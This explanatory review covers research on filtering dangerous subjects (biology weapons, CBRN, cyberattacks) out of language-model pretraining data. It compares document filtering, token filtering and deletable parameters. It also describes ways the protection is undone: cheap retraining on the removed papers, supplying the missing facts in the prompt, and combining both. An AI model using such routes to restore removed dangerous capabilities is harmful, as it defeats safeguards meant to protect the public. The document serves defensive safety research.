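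1. Software searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the dangerous subject. Documents with too few of these terms stay in the corpus without another look.
2. A small classifier assesses the remaining documents and discards those that seem to be about the dangerous subject.

The whole process took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training because a word search needs so little. The stricter filter, described earlier, skips the classifier. The milder version uses the classifier only on the mid-training data, where it removes about 5 percent of the documents instead of 9.

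The filter catches a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier finds 98 percent of the documents it is meant to find, but more than half of the documents it flags are about something else.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total as the unfiltered one. The standard multiple-choice test of this subject is an unreliable measure of what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

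On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Filtering preserved unrelated abilities such as common sense, reading comprehension and performance in exam subjects outside biology.

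### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering is generally harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, most of which fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. In all but one of the tests, the filtered models resisted this training better than models with circuit breaking, one such safeguard. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

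The attack was small, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run would cost about $50 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They expect finding the right text to be harder. The test they used and its documents cost over $200,000 to make, and the test deliberately avoids truly dangerous material.

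Maiwald and colleagues show that filtering can be undone cheaply when the removed data is easy to find. They trained models to predict protein sequences, much as language models predict words, and left viral proteins out of some of the training sets. With 3 billion parameters, the filtered model was clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but just as good with other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost between 47 and 79 dollars in chip time. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't have to write or collect anything.

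An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

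It is unclear how much this helps an attacker, because a person who can find the right paper could also read it themselves. Human experts search the literature of their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the papers with wrong facts, then mixing the results into the mid-training data. This added no convincing protection, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The false papers may have taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

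### Anthropic's weapons-data experiment

Anthropic tried filtering its own pretraining data in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretraining a medium-sized model on the rest. They report a 33 percent reduction on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, but the raw score fell only 2.9 points, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent.

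The larger figure comes from measuring both scores against the 25 percent that guessing would achieve:

share of ability kept = (accuracy with filtering − 25) / (accuracy without filtering − 25)

This gives 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67, so the model lost a third of the little knowledge it had. Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors, and each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. The unfiltered model scored close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with good knowledge of the subject.

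Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what counts as dangerous, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. But when they added the large model as a second check, the filter stopped working and the score on the dangerous questions rose slightly, probably because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

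Filtering preserved other abilities, including prose, code and general exam subjects, though the mathematics results were noisy. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues left retraining attacks to future work.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is dangerous. But models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from quotations scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of the page.

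The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a related subject. To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks down a language model's activations into thousands of features, each with a short description. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and also marked neighbouring tokens that activated one. For example, all three words in "insert the catheter" should count, although only "catheter" is a medical term. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the corpus.

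The researchers tried two treatments for the marked tokens. In one, the model could see the tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. Both treatments reduced medical knowledge more than document filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge.

The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, because by the usual rule of thumb the largest model took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. But the model also did poorly on other tests. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, and it answered ordinary health questions with statements such as "Bone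 cysts are a type of bacteria".

A model without medical knowledge should refuse medical questions rather than invent answers. Rathi and Radford found that such a model can learn when to refuse, even though removing toxic text had made models worse at recognising toxicity. After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

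Their explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists of familiar words, so this doesn't work for it. This also limits the method's uses. The filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they couldn't learn to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

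Every filter misses some dangerous documents, and the model then trains on them. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried to reduce the harm from these misses. They trained a model on the dangerous documents rather than discarding them, but steered what it learned from them into a small set of parameters that they could later delete.

In each layer they reserved a small part of the network, such as one of 32 attention heads. Training then depended on the label:

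- **Dangerous text** changes only the reserved parameters.
- **Text known to be safe** passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- **Everything else** trains the whole model as usual.

The method should help with unlabelled text, which includes the dangerous documents that the classifier missed. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too, even though the training procedure doesn't restrict its updates to them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

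Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

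They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much retraining on biology articles brought it back to the level of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Retraining needed, millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (further training meant to erase the subject) | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
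| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 |

Deletion was as hard to reverse as broad filtering, but it left the model with more knowledge of chemistry and medicine. It took about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability. These results come from very small models and from tests on Spanish and encyclopedia biology. Shilov and colleagues expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the information in the prompt.

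### Filtering in released models

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot didn't want the release to extend what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

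The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. But this was hardly a test of pretraining filters, because the new model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The cuts can't have changed what K3 had already learned from the web.

Hacking may also be a poor candidate for filtering. A model trained extensively on programming learns to find errors in code, and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as repairing it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem.

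They also report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, the downloadable models OpenAI released in August 2025. The finding comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Even then, the larger model stayed below the level OpenAI classes as high risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is reassuring about the release, but it is not evidence that the filter worked, since the model may not have been capable enough to reach that level even without the filter. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to say why one filter worked and another didn't.

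### How strong is the protection?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, but warns that it may also damage useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar figure. Both appear to be based on *Deep Ignorance*, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

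Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies more widely in other experiments. In the Wikipedia test above, undoing a filter took about seven times as much retraining as undoing unlearning. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant to retraining as unlearning, while removing tokens was 13 times as resistant. The experiments used different methods and subjects, so no single multiple applies to filtering in general.

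The *International AI Safety Report* also points out that nobody knows how well such protections work against real attackers. The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available but recommends combining it with others.

### Open questions

Casper and colleagues ask whether a model could acquire a dangerous ability from harmless documents. A small model did something similar in the invented world of drugs described earlier. A classifier flags text about a dangerous subject, so it could miss text that helps build the ability but is about something else.

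Another gap is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus. A model trained on dozens of languages could learn a fact from a Portuguese page and repeat it in English, so its developer needs a filter that works in all those languages.

Filtering had more effect on larger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered protein models gained only 36 percent as much skill with viral mutations as the unfiltered ones did. But larger models also learn more from each example, so a handful of missed documents might eventually be enough to teach them the dangerous knowledge, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse. Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

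Filtering can also hurt legitimate users. A model that can't help someone build a biological weapon may also be less useful to a vaccine researcher, and current filters discard many harmless papers along with the dangerous ones. A company could offer one version with the dangerous knowledge and one without it. With removable parameters, one training run produces both, since the developer has the full model before deleting those parameters. With token filtering, a developer could train the missing subject back in for trusted users with a reasonable amount of compute.

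O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement that uses the filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still work with information in its prompt. A company could connect the model to a restricted scientific library only for approved researchers. This works only while the company runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can connect the model to any library.
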